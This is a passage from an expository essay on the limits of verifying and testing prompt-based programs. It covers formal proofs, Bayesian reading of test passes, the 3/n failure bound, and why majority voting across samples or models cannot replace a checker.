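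Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in that fully proved set. The competition's benchmark for image-classifying transformers used networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a method that handles a transformer of 265,000 parameters in about 54 seconds per input. The method also certified at least 90% of 30 inputs to BERT-tiny, a very small language model, but only against tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text.

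One benchmark in the competition concerns language, and it shows how much such a proof can leave out. Its networks classify messages by whether they ask if the speaker is a robot, or by whether they are medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network, not the language model. To cover different wordings of a sentence, the benchmark's designers took the lists for several paraphrases and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The tool must prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

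The two best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A paraphrase the designers did not anticipate may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

Floating-point arithmetic is also a problem. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the network rounds, so an input very close to the boundary can count as a counterexample on one system and not on another. The competition therefore fixes the software version and platform used to check counterexamples. A proof about a hosted language model would also have to fix the order of additions, as the batch-invariant routines do.

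Some of the limits on the size of network that can be verified are engineering problems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify GPU memory as a bottleneck, and they reduced peak memory use by 34–39% on some networks by dividing the weights between two GPUs. AI may also speed up the development of verifiers. In two months, two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to create the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. Better engineering will not change the worst-case results, but those results do not show that any particular language model is impossible to verify. As of 2026, no published method can verify models close to the size of those that developers use for prompt programs.

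### Tasks with no formal specification

Even a tool that could handle a model of any size would need a formal statement of what to prove. Suppose the prompt is "Summarise this complaint fairly". A developer could formalise some requirements, such as that the summary must have at most 100 words, mention both parties and include no names that aren't in the complaint. But a summary that reports the tenant's claims as "allegations" and the landlord's as "explanations" could meet all these requirements and still be unfair. Nobody has a formula that separates fair summaries from unfair ones, and two careful readers may disagree about a particular summary.

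In software testing, an oracle is a procedure for distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues observe that prompts often ask for qualities such as helpfulness or politeness, for which no exact oracle exists. Developers then rely on human reviewers, who are slow and have their own biases, or on a second model, which may overlook the same problems as the first.

The difficulty comes from the task and would be the same if the developer wrote the summariser in Python. Sorting has an exact oracle, so code can check the output of the prompt "Sort these numbers" just as it checks the output of a sorting program.

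Code can check only part of the output for many tasks. Suppose a model is prompted to read an invoice and return the individual charges and the total. Code can confirm that the charges add up to the total, but not that they match the charges on the invoice. If the model misread two prices and the errors cancelled out, the output would still pass.

Better engineering can let a machine check more of a task, but it cannot supply the missing definition of "fair" when the task is to summarise fairly. A developer who replaces "fair" with a word limit and a list of required names has specified a different task.

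### Meaning that depends on context

Large symbolic programs are manageable because a developer can check the parts separately. If one function always returns a sorted list and another works correctly on any sorted list, the second works on the output of the first. The developer can also rewrite the first function without rechecking the second, as long as the new version still returns a sorted list.

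The sentences of a prompt have no such independence. Each token the model writes can depend on everything before it, so an instruction's effect can change when the text around it changes. Suppose a developer adds "Keep your answers short" to a prompt that sorts customer complaints into categories and explains each choice. The new sentence is meant to shorten the explanations, but it may also change the categories, and the developer cannot rule this out by reading the prompt. Participants in the interviews by Liang and colleagues reported this kind of problem when new requirements made a model stop following old ones.

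A small change can spread far. In the Feynman experiment, rounding differences first split the 1,000 answers into two groups at a single token, and by the end there were 80 different versions.

Chen and colleagues note that a syntax error in code typically stops the program with a message showing where the problem is. A typing error in a prompt may have no effect or may subtly change the meaning, and the model will produce an answer either way. They also warn that repairing one part of a prompt can introduce a fault in another. Without a way to work out which behaviour an edit could affect, a careful developer has to retest everything. Records of the edits may also be missing, since one study that Chen and colleagues cite found that developers documented only 21.9% of changes to prompts.

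A model update is a bigger change than any edit to a prompt's wording, because it replaces the weights that determine what every sentence does. New versions of Python occasionally break old code too, but Python has written rules, and its maintainers can list what has changed. No such list exists for new weights. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend validating prompts again after each update.

Engineering can solve part of this. A developer who keeps a copy of an open model decides when to update it. Developers can also divide a task among several prompts and have ordinary code check the format of what passes between them, or use a prompt language with formal semantics. The code can then guarantee, for example, that the second prompt receives a date, but not that the first prompt picked the right one, and a mistake there will carry through to the end. Full composition would require a guarantee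 about the content of each part, which brings back the problems of opaque execution and missing specifications.

### Program-style reasoning in natural language

One possible reply is that proofs do not need formal languages. People reason carefully about programs in plain English, so perhaps a language model could do the same and check work that has no formal specification. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this idea. Its system checks Python code, not prompts, but it checks the code against requirements written in natural language.

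HoarePrompt borrows Hoare's notation and fills in the conditions with ordinary sentences. Their example is

{x is a full name} `x = x.split()[0]` {x is a first name}.

The code keeps the first word of x. A model reads the requirements and describes the valid inputs. It then works through the program, writing down what must be true after each piece. For a loop, it describes each of the first three iterations and generalises from them. The system inserts the main descriptions into the code as comments. A model then reads the commented code and judges whether the program meets the requirements.

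The descriptions can help a model find bugs it would otherwise miss. In one example, a program is meant to find the largest product of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list, but a wrongly indented line makes it update its best result only once, after the loop has ended. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, found the bug in 50% of attempts without the descriptions and in 100% with them. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 0% and 12%.

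The main experiment used 645 programs submitted to programming contests in 2024, of which 322 were wrong. Bouras and colleagues scored four models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgments and 0 for judgments no better than chance. HoarePrompt scored between 0.16 and 0.26, an average improvement of 61% over asking the same models to think step by step. It also used about 64 times as many tokens.

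The improvement is large in relative terms, but the scores are much closer to chance than to perfection. On average, HoarePrompt accepted 71% of the correct programs and 50% of the wrong ones. At those rates, about two in five of the programs it accepted were wrong. Bouras and colleagues state that the method gives no formal guarantee of correctness. In the errors they examined, some descriptions left out edge cases, and the model generalised some loops wrongly. Sometimes the code looked so much like the requirements that the model ignored a description that contradicted it.

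All four models date from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better, but they would still be imperfect verifiers. In Hoare's logic, fixed rules determine whether Post follows from Pre and the code, and a machine can apply them. In HoarePrompt, one model call writes the description and another classifies the program as correct or incorrect, and either can be wrong.

In the example with names, the second condition is false for "Nagy Anna", because Hungarians put the family name first and the code returns the family name. Writing a formal proof would have exposed this exception, because someone would first have to define "full name" and "first name". In plain English the claim sounds right, so a reader or a model can easily accept it.

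HoarePrompt also relies on Python code having pieces that run in a known order, which lets it describe the program's state after each piece. Prompts lack this structure, so an instruction such as "Summarise this complaint fairly" has no intermediate points at which to describe a state.

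## What do a few passed tests prove about each kind of program?

A developer who cannot prove a prompt correct can still test it. Suppose a regular expression and a prompt for recognising phone numbers each pass three tests. Many programmers would trust the regular expression but still doubt the prompt. Zheng and colleagues show that this can be reasonable, because the meaning of a test result depends on how well programs of that kind usually perform.

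### Tests as coin tosses

Zheng and colleagues treat each test as a biased coin toss that comes up "pass" with probability θ, the program's performance. If the tosses are independent, the probability of a particular sequence of *a* passes and *b* failures is θ^a(1 − θ)^b. A program with θ = 0.9 passes three tests in a row 73% of the time, compared with 12.5% for one with θ = 0.5.

Each toss needs a fresh input drawn from the task, because repeated runs on one phone number may reveal little about the others.

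The developer knows the results and wants to work back to θ. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) × θ^a(1 − θ)^b.

P(θ) is the prior, which describes how common each level of performance is among programs of this kind before any testing. The left side is the posterior, which is the prior updated with the test results. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the values to add up to 1. If a regular expression and a prompt have the same test results, the factor θ^a(1 − θ)^b is the same for both, so any difference between their posteriors comes from their priors.

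### Measuring the two priors

To estimate the priors, Zheng and colleagues chose 70 tasks that code and prompts could both reasonably solve. Twenty asked for a regular expression that fits a description, and ten came from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. The other forty gave only examples, and the program had to follow the rule behind them. Twenty of these used lists, and twenty were puzzles from ARC, a reasoning benchmark.

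Each task had ten programs of each kind, for a total of 700 of each. Each program was tested on about 100 instances, and most symbolic programs got either all of them right or all of them wrong. The prompt programs' scores varied much more, and many were nearly perfect. This is probably because code applies the same rule to every input, so a function built on the wrong rule tends to fail everywhere, while a model that can follow the right rule may still get some inputs wrong.

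### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the prior matters. Suppose 48% of symbolic programs are perfect (θ = 1), 48% are useless (θ = 0) and 4% have θ = 0.9. Among prompt programs, suppose 25% are perfect, 50% have θ = 0.9 and 25% have θ = 0.5. The table shows how three passed tests affect each group.

| Program | Share before testing | Chance of three passes | Share after three passes |
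|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, perfect | 48% | 100% | 94% |
| Symbolic, θ = 0.9 | 4% | 73% | 6% |
| Symbolic, useless | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt, perfect | 25% | 100% | 39% |
| Prompt, θ = 0.9 | 50% | 73% | 56% |
| Prompt, θ = 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 5% |

One passed test rules out the useless programs and raises the probability that a symbolic program is perfect from 48% to 93%. The next two passes add about one percentage point. The prompt program would need 33 passes in a row to reach 94%.

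Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, give a formula that explains the difference. Suppose a share p of programs is perfect, and each faulty program fails a test with probability h, which they call its testability. After T passes and no failures,

P(perfect) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h)^T).

Passing tests is convincing when a faulty program would probably have failed them. A useless program fails every test (h = 1), so one test exposes it. A prompt that is right 90% of the time (θ = 0.9) has only a 10% chance of failing each test (h = 0.1), so each test catches only a tenth of the remaining prompts of this kind.

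The invented prompt program may still be good enough to use. After three passes, it has a 92% chance of handling the next input correctly, against 99.4% for the symbolic program. The gap widens as the programs handle more inputs. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (1998), Bertolino and Strigini point out that a program's chance of never failing is at least its chance of being perfect, however long it runs. The symbolic program therefore has a 94% chance of handling the next 100 inputs correctly. The prompt program has a 39% chance, because a program with θ = 0.9 almost never gets 100 inputs right in a row.

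### A bound that needs no prior

Developers rarely know the prior for their own program. A rule from medical statistics does without one. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, though it is poor for very small n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised the rule in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a record of no complications as proof that an operation is safe.

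By the exact formula, three passes show only that the failure rate is below 63%. Thirty passes lower that bound to 9.5%, and 300 lower it to 1%. Showing that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The bound is the same for regular expressions and prompts because it depends only on the test results.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests, which check whether a model produces harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, which is more than the 299 needed to show a failure rate below 1% but far too few for rarer failures. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would pass them all 77% of the time. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a model is the safer of the two.

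A developer must restart the count of passes whenever the program changes. Bertolino and Strigini make this point about critical software, where nobody can be sure that a fix has worked or has not broken something else. The point applies at least as strongly to prompts, because a new sentence can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. If a developer edits a prompt until it passes 30 examples, those passes are not 30 independent trials, so the developer needs fresh examples to test the final version.

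Tests that a model sees while writing code have a similar problem. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that models solved more programming problems when the prompt included the tests, even when it described them as for evaluation only. Some of the improvement may be real, since tests help explain what the user wants. But passing a test the model has seen is weaker evidence than passing a new one.

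### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

The "95%" in the bound describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this program's failure rate is below the limit.

Bertolino and Strigini show that the confidence level for the claim that a program is perfect can differ greatly from the probability that it is perfect. If 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect and each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a set of tests, all 200 perfect programs will pass, but so will about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has "95% confidence" but only a 29% chance of being perfect. They also compare a program by "notorious incompetents" with one by the best company in the field. After passing the same few tests, both programs have the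 same confidence level, though nobody would trust them equally.

A developer may know only part of the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Their method then finds the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

Suppose the developer assumes only that 25% of prompts like this one are perfect, and the prompt passes three tests. The least favourable assumption about the other 75% is that they all have θ of about 0.63, since much worse prompts would probably have failed one of the three tests and much better ones would probably pass the next. Even then, this prompt has an 84% chance of passing the next test, compared with 92% under the full invented prior. The developer can use the 84% figure without guessing how the imperfect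 prompts perform.

### Borrowing a prior from similar prompts

Another option is to look at how similar prompts have performed. Zheng and colleagues built a method called RAP, for "retrieved approximate prior", which starts from a corpus of problems and prompts. A problem here is a single item, such as one exam question. Given a new prompt and a few test examples, RAP works as follows:

1. It finds the problems in the corpus whose text is most similar to the test examples. The researchers set the number to 100.
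2. It runs the new prompt on those problems and selects the five corpus prompts whose pattern of right and wrong answers agrees with it most closely.
3. It turns each selected prompt's record into a curve over possible values of θ. A prompt with a right answers and b wrong ones gets a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1, a standard curve that peaks at a/(a + b).
4. It limits the weight of each curve to roughly that of 40 tests. It can reduce the weight further if the curve disagrees with the new prompt's results on the test examples.
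5. It adds the new prompt's own passes and failures to each curve and averages the five.

Suppose one of the selected prompts got 60 of 100 similar problems right. After step 4, its record counts as about 24 right and 16 wrong. If the new prompt then passes three tests, this curve predicts a success rate of 63%. A developer who started with every value of θ equally likely would predict 80% from the same three passes. If the new prompt resembles the old one, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

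The researchers tested RAP on 60 prompt programs that answered exam questions in six subjects, wrote Python code or carried out tasks in a simulated household. They compared its predictions with each program's score on 200 other problems. RAP's predictions were more accurate than those made by starting with all values of θ equally likely or by using the records of every prompt in the corpus. This held whether or not the corpus included problems from the same field as the new prompt, though predictions were better when it did. Building the priors for all the experiments cost about $300 in model use.

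RAP can go wrong when problems look alike but are not equally hard for the model. Chemistry and engineering questions have similar wording, yet prompts performed quite differently on them. A developer with an engineering prompt could therefore take a misleading prior from chemistry.

Step 4 is meant to limit the damage, but the adjustment for disagreement is weaker than it sounds. A record of 100 problems starts with far more weight than the cap allows, and the researchers' formula brings that weight below the cap only if the two curves are more than about 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. When the curves are closer, only the cap protects the developer. After 40 tests of the new prompt, its own results count as much as the borrowed record, and further tests give them more weight.

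### How far the two priors generalise

The experiment counts a program as "perfect" if it made no mistakes on about 100 instances. By the 3/n rule, such a program could still fail on up to 3% of inputs. Some of the symbolic programs at the top of the scale may therefore have rare bugs that the experiment could not detect.

Results in *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggest that such bugs are common enough to matter. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model for writing code, solved 83.5% of HumanEval's problems when its programs were checked with about eight tests per problem, but 77.4% when about 750 more tests per problem were added. So about 7% of the programs that passed the short test suite were wrong.

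The programs that failed the longer suite still passed about 59% of its tests on average, while faulty programs for harder problems from programming contests passed only about 10%. Test writers often choose awkward inputs, so these shares are not values of θ. But they suggest that the all-or-nothing pattern is stronger for some kinds of code than for others, and that the worked example's 4% share of nearly right programs may be too low for ordinary Python functions.

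Zheng and colleagues say they would ideally have hired human programmers as well as using a model. People may make different mistakes, and they usually revise a program before relying on it. The prompt programs also ran on small or old models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a version of Llama 3.1 trained further for the ARC puzzles. The experiment used only 70 tasks, all chosen because code could solve them, so it provides little evidence about prompts for work such as summarising complaints.

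The coin-toss model also assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the inputs the program will face in use. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence greatly changed what an assessor could claim.

### Stronger models

Zheng and colleagues also compared prompt programs run on GPT-4o-mini with ones run on the stronger GPT-5-mini. The prior for programs on GPT-5-mini looked more like that of symbolic programs. RAP still gave the best predictions, but by a smaller margin, because a developer who borrowed no prior did relatively better with GPT-5-mini. The contrast between code and prompts thus depends partly on the model that runs the prompt, and it may shrink as models improve.

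Both of those models are now old. Newer benchmarks do not estimate the prior over θ, but several repeat the same input many times, which shows whether a model is right consistently or only sometimes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used 544 questions that are easy for people. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 507 requests to the support and operations staff of fictional companies, and *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) used financial audit tasks.

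| Benchmark | Model | Right on one run | Right on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (4 runs) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Easy questions (4 runs) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% |
| Business requests (20 runs) | GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 47% |
| Business requests (20 runs) | GPT-5.2 | 46% | 12% |
| Audits (8 runs) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Audits (8 runs) | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
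| Audits (8 runs) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

On the first two benchmarks, the stronger model is also much more consistent. On the audits, however, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash on a single run, but there were fewer that it solved on all eight. But it was fairly consistent on the business requests, and its success rate barely changed over ten attempts in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning with data. Consistency seems to depend on the task as well as on the strength of the model.

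A program can answer each input consistently and still fail part of a task, since it may be consistently wrong on some inputs. Kelly and colleagues offer some evidence of this from questions in groups of four close variants. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all four runs of a question 93.8% of the time. If it had either mastered a whole group or failed all of it, it would have got every run of every variant right in about 94% of groups. If its failures on different variants were unrelated, the figure would be 77.4%. The actual figure was 80.5%, so the model was often right on most of a group and wrong on the rest.

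The other leading models showed the same pattern. When one of the top twelve failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right on every run. These questions are not typical, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed. However, the results show that models can still get most variants of a question right and fail on another, even when most people find the task easy.

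Better models can also make the remaining faults harder to find. Suppose half of all prompts on a future model are perfect and the other half have θ = 0.99. Three passes then raise the probability that a prompt is perfect only from 50% to 51%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 passes. For many uses this would not matter, because even the worse prompts are right 99% of the time. But a service that handled 10,000 requests a day with one of the worse prompts would give about 100 wrong answers daily, and three tests would almost certainly have missed the problem.

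## What does a majority vote among samples establish?

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among sampled answers. The method needs no checker or extra training, only a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

### How self-consistency works

1. The prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
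2. The software draws several outputs at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies.
3. It extracts the final answer from each output, for example the number after "The answer is".
4. It ignores the reasoning and returns the answer that occurs most often.

In one of the original examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rides between the stops. At temperature zero, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled outputs gave the right answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

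Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones. A mistake in Henry's problem might lead to 40, 45 or 35, so the votes for wrong answers should be split.

With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. On most benchmarks, five or ten samples gave most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the output, adjusted for length, scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count.

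Voting requires software to be able to tell whether two answers are the same. It suits the phone-number prompt, which returns yes or no, but not "Summarise this complaint fairly", because a hundred samples would probably give a hundred different summaries. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the method to open text with a measure of whether two outputs agree, though that measure could be wrong.

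### Gains on newer models

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports results for two newer models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Instead of counting votes, Loo had a second model pick the consensus answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Samples | Without voting | With voting |
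|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 512 | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 512 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | 15 | 98% | 99.6% |

Loo argues that voting has become wasteful, since Gemini used about 15 times as many tokens to gain 1.6 percentage points. That is a large increase in tokens, but a strong model makes few errors, so voting can raise its accuracy only slightly. Voting removed about 41% of PaLM's errors, 44% of Qwen3-8B's and 63% of GPT-OSS-120B's. These figures come from different benchmarks and sample counts, so they don't show a trend, but nothing in them suggests that voting has stopped working.

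Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, made a fairer comparison. He drew eight samples per problem from four models that reason at length before answering and four that do not. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. On balance, it eliminated about a quarter of the errors in each group.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

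The argument for trusting a majority goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury chooses between two answers and is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

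The theorem also works in reverse. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 jurors is right only 2% of the time.

When a developer sends the same prompt to one model many times, each output is a random draw that does not affect the next, so a lack of independence does not explain why voting fails. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions in which the same small model attempted the same problems. The success rate on each problem barely changed between sessions, which is what independent draws would produce.

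The condition that usually fails is p > 1/2, because it must hold for each question, not just on average. Suppose 60% of a model's samples on a set of yes/no questions are right. The model might be right 90% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6). A large vote would then be right on almost all of the first group and wrong on almost all of the second, so its accuracy would be about 60%, the same as a single sample's.

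### The modal ceiling

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other. By the law of large numbers, as the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer a approaches p(a), the probability that a sample gives that answer. If one answer is more probable than every other, it is called the modal answer, and it will eventually lead the count and stay there.

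The accuracy of a large vote on a single question is therefore either 100% or 0%, depending on whether the modal answer is right. Over a set of questions, accuracy approaches the share whose modal answer is right, a limit Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. *Best-of-∞* (2025) had already analysed voting with unlimited samples and devised a rule for stopping early once the leading answer is clear.

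Two invented questions illustrate this. On the first, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.40 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. On the second, it gives the right answer with probability 0.30 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. The table shows the probability that a vote returns the right answer, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | First question (right answer at 0.40) | Second question (right answer at 0.30) |
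|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 20 | 54% | 19% |
| 100 | 71% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 97% | almost 0% |

Voting succeeds on the first question, but it takes many samples because the right answer leads by only five percentage points. Bay and Yearick advise stopping after a few dozen samples because accuracy over a whole benchmark changes little after that, but a single question with a narrow lead can need far more.

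On the second question, twenty samples contain the right answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. Yet a majority vote among those twenty is less likely to be right than a single sample, and adding more votes makes it even less likely. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) states that coverage can approach 100% if the right answer has any chance of appearing, whereas voting accuracy can do so only if the right answer is the single most probable one.

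A majority vote over many samples makes a random prompt program nearly deterministic, but the θ of the voted output may be higher or lower than that of a single sample.

### The gap on real problems

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting on MATH-500 by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, attempt each problem 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88% at 256 attempts, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. So on roughly 43% of the problems, the model produced a right answer at least once but the vote returned a wrong one.

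Voting still helped a great deal here because the errors were scattered. The right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%.

The gap was smaller where the model was stronger or the problems easier. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage with 10,000 samples, while voting levelled off at 87%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, voting reached 97%. These are all old models, and the first is tiny even for its time, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in 2026. The ceiling on voting follows from the mathematics, so it applies to any model.

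Majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions.

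Both can be true because most of the losses are small. If a model picks the right option 15% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 15 points. A few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points, which was enough to raise the average. Llama's single answers were barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen's result is more informative.

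Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least 75% of the first eight samples agree, and otherwise takes a full vote of 64. The rule saved samples, and its accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of what a full vote on every question achieved. But it did not identify the questions on which voting would do harm, so a developer could not use it to vote only where voting helps.

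### Polling several models

If one model's most common answer is wrong, a developer could ask other models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling can identify correct answers when there is no way to check them. They used five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen). For each question, they drew 25 samples per model at each of two temperatures. They counted votes within each model and across all five, which gave 125 pooled votes per question.

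The questions came from four sources, and each had two possible answers. BoolQ contains questions about facts, and Com2Sense contains questions about whether a described situation makes sense. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions, and the researchers used the 35 with yes/no answers. They wrote the fourth set themselves, about events after the models' training data ended.

They compared five ways of choosing an answer:

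- a plain majority vote;
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by how popular the models predicted each answer would be;
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule is meant for cases where only a minority knows the answer. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but on average they predict that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no", correctly, since the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works if the people who know the answer also know that most others don't.

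None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. The table shows the results for plain majority votes within each model, as a range from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Questions | Number | Single sample | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, yes/no only | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% |
| BoolQ | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Com2Sense (four models) | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% |
| Future events | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% |

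On Com2Sense, voting lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B from 65% to 41%. The right answer must therefore have received at least two fifths of the votes, on average, on the questions that the vote got wrong. A single sample would often be right on such questions, but a vote is almost always wrong when the right answer is even slightly less common than a wrong one. On BoolQ, voting raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 74% to 80%.

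The HLE scores are far below the 50% that coin flips would give, probably partly because HLE was built from questions that leading models of the time could not answer. Choosing questions this way favours those with a tempting wrong answer, where voting should do worst.

The surprisingly popular rule also failed on HLE, where the opposite of its recommendation was right 80% of the time. On the other benchmarks, the opposite did no better than chance. A developer could not know in advance whether to follow the rule or reverse it.

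#### Shared errors

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues trace these failures to errors that the models share. In a separate test on problems from the MATH benchmark, several models often got the same question wrong, and in 53% of those cases they gave the same wrong answer. This is stronger evidence of shared errors than agreement on a yes/no question would be, because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers.

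Models might share errors because they learned the same false facts. To test whether this was the only reason, the researchers wrote 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, and models could not have learned any facts about the characters. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, so models can agree even when there is no right answer. The highest score on Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from each model's overall preferences for each letter.

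The random strings do not show how much of the agreement on real questions comes from the same source. Habits that shape a model's answers when it has no relevant information may have little effect when it has some.

#### How far the result extends

Yes/no questions are in one respect the least favourable case for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable. All wrong answers to a yes/no question are identical, so the right answer needs more than half the votes to win. On other questions, wrong answers can differ and split the vote. In Bay and Yearick's data, this let the right answer win on many problems where it had less than half.

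The basic prompt also asked for "just YES or NO", whereas self-consistency relies on different written lines of reasoning. With at most 100 questions per set, a vote's accuracy was typically uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. The experiment included no closed models, such as those from Anthropic or the main OpenAI series.

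The results are strong evidence against treating a poll as a general substitute for a checker, but they do not show that voting is useless wherever a checker is missing. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of the study for the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a more modest use for polls, as a warning that a question needs a search for evidence or a human reviewer.

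Filtering samples by confidence may work better than weighting their votes. *Deep Think with Confidence* discards samples whose token probabilities suggest uncertainty, then takes a vote. With 512 samples on AIME 2025, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9%. Althoubi, who weighted votes instead of discarding them, found no significant improvement over a plain vote in any of 280 comparisons.

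### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that voting within one model cannot fix. They asked each model a question once at temperature zero and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning, and inconsistent if the first answer was wrong and the 16 did not all have the same meaning.

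They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose. Self-consistent errors, which resampling cannot reveal, therefore made up a growing share of the errors that remained. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives fairly little variety, so some of these errors might have become inconsistent at a higher temperature.

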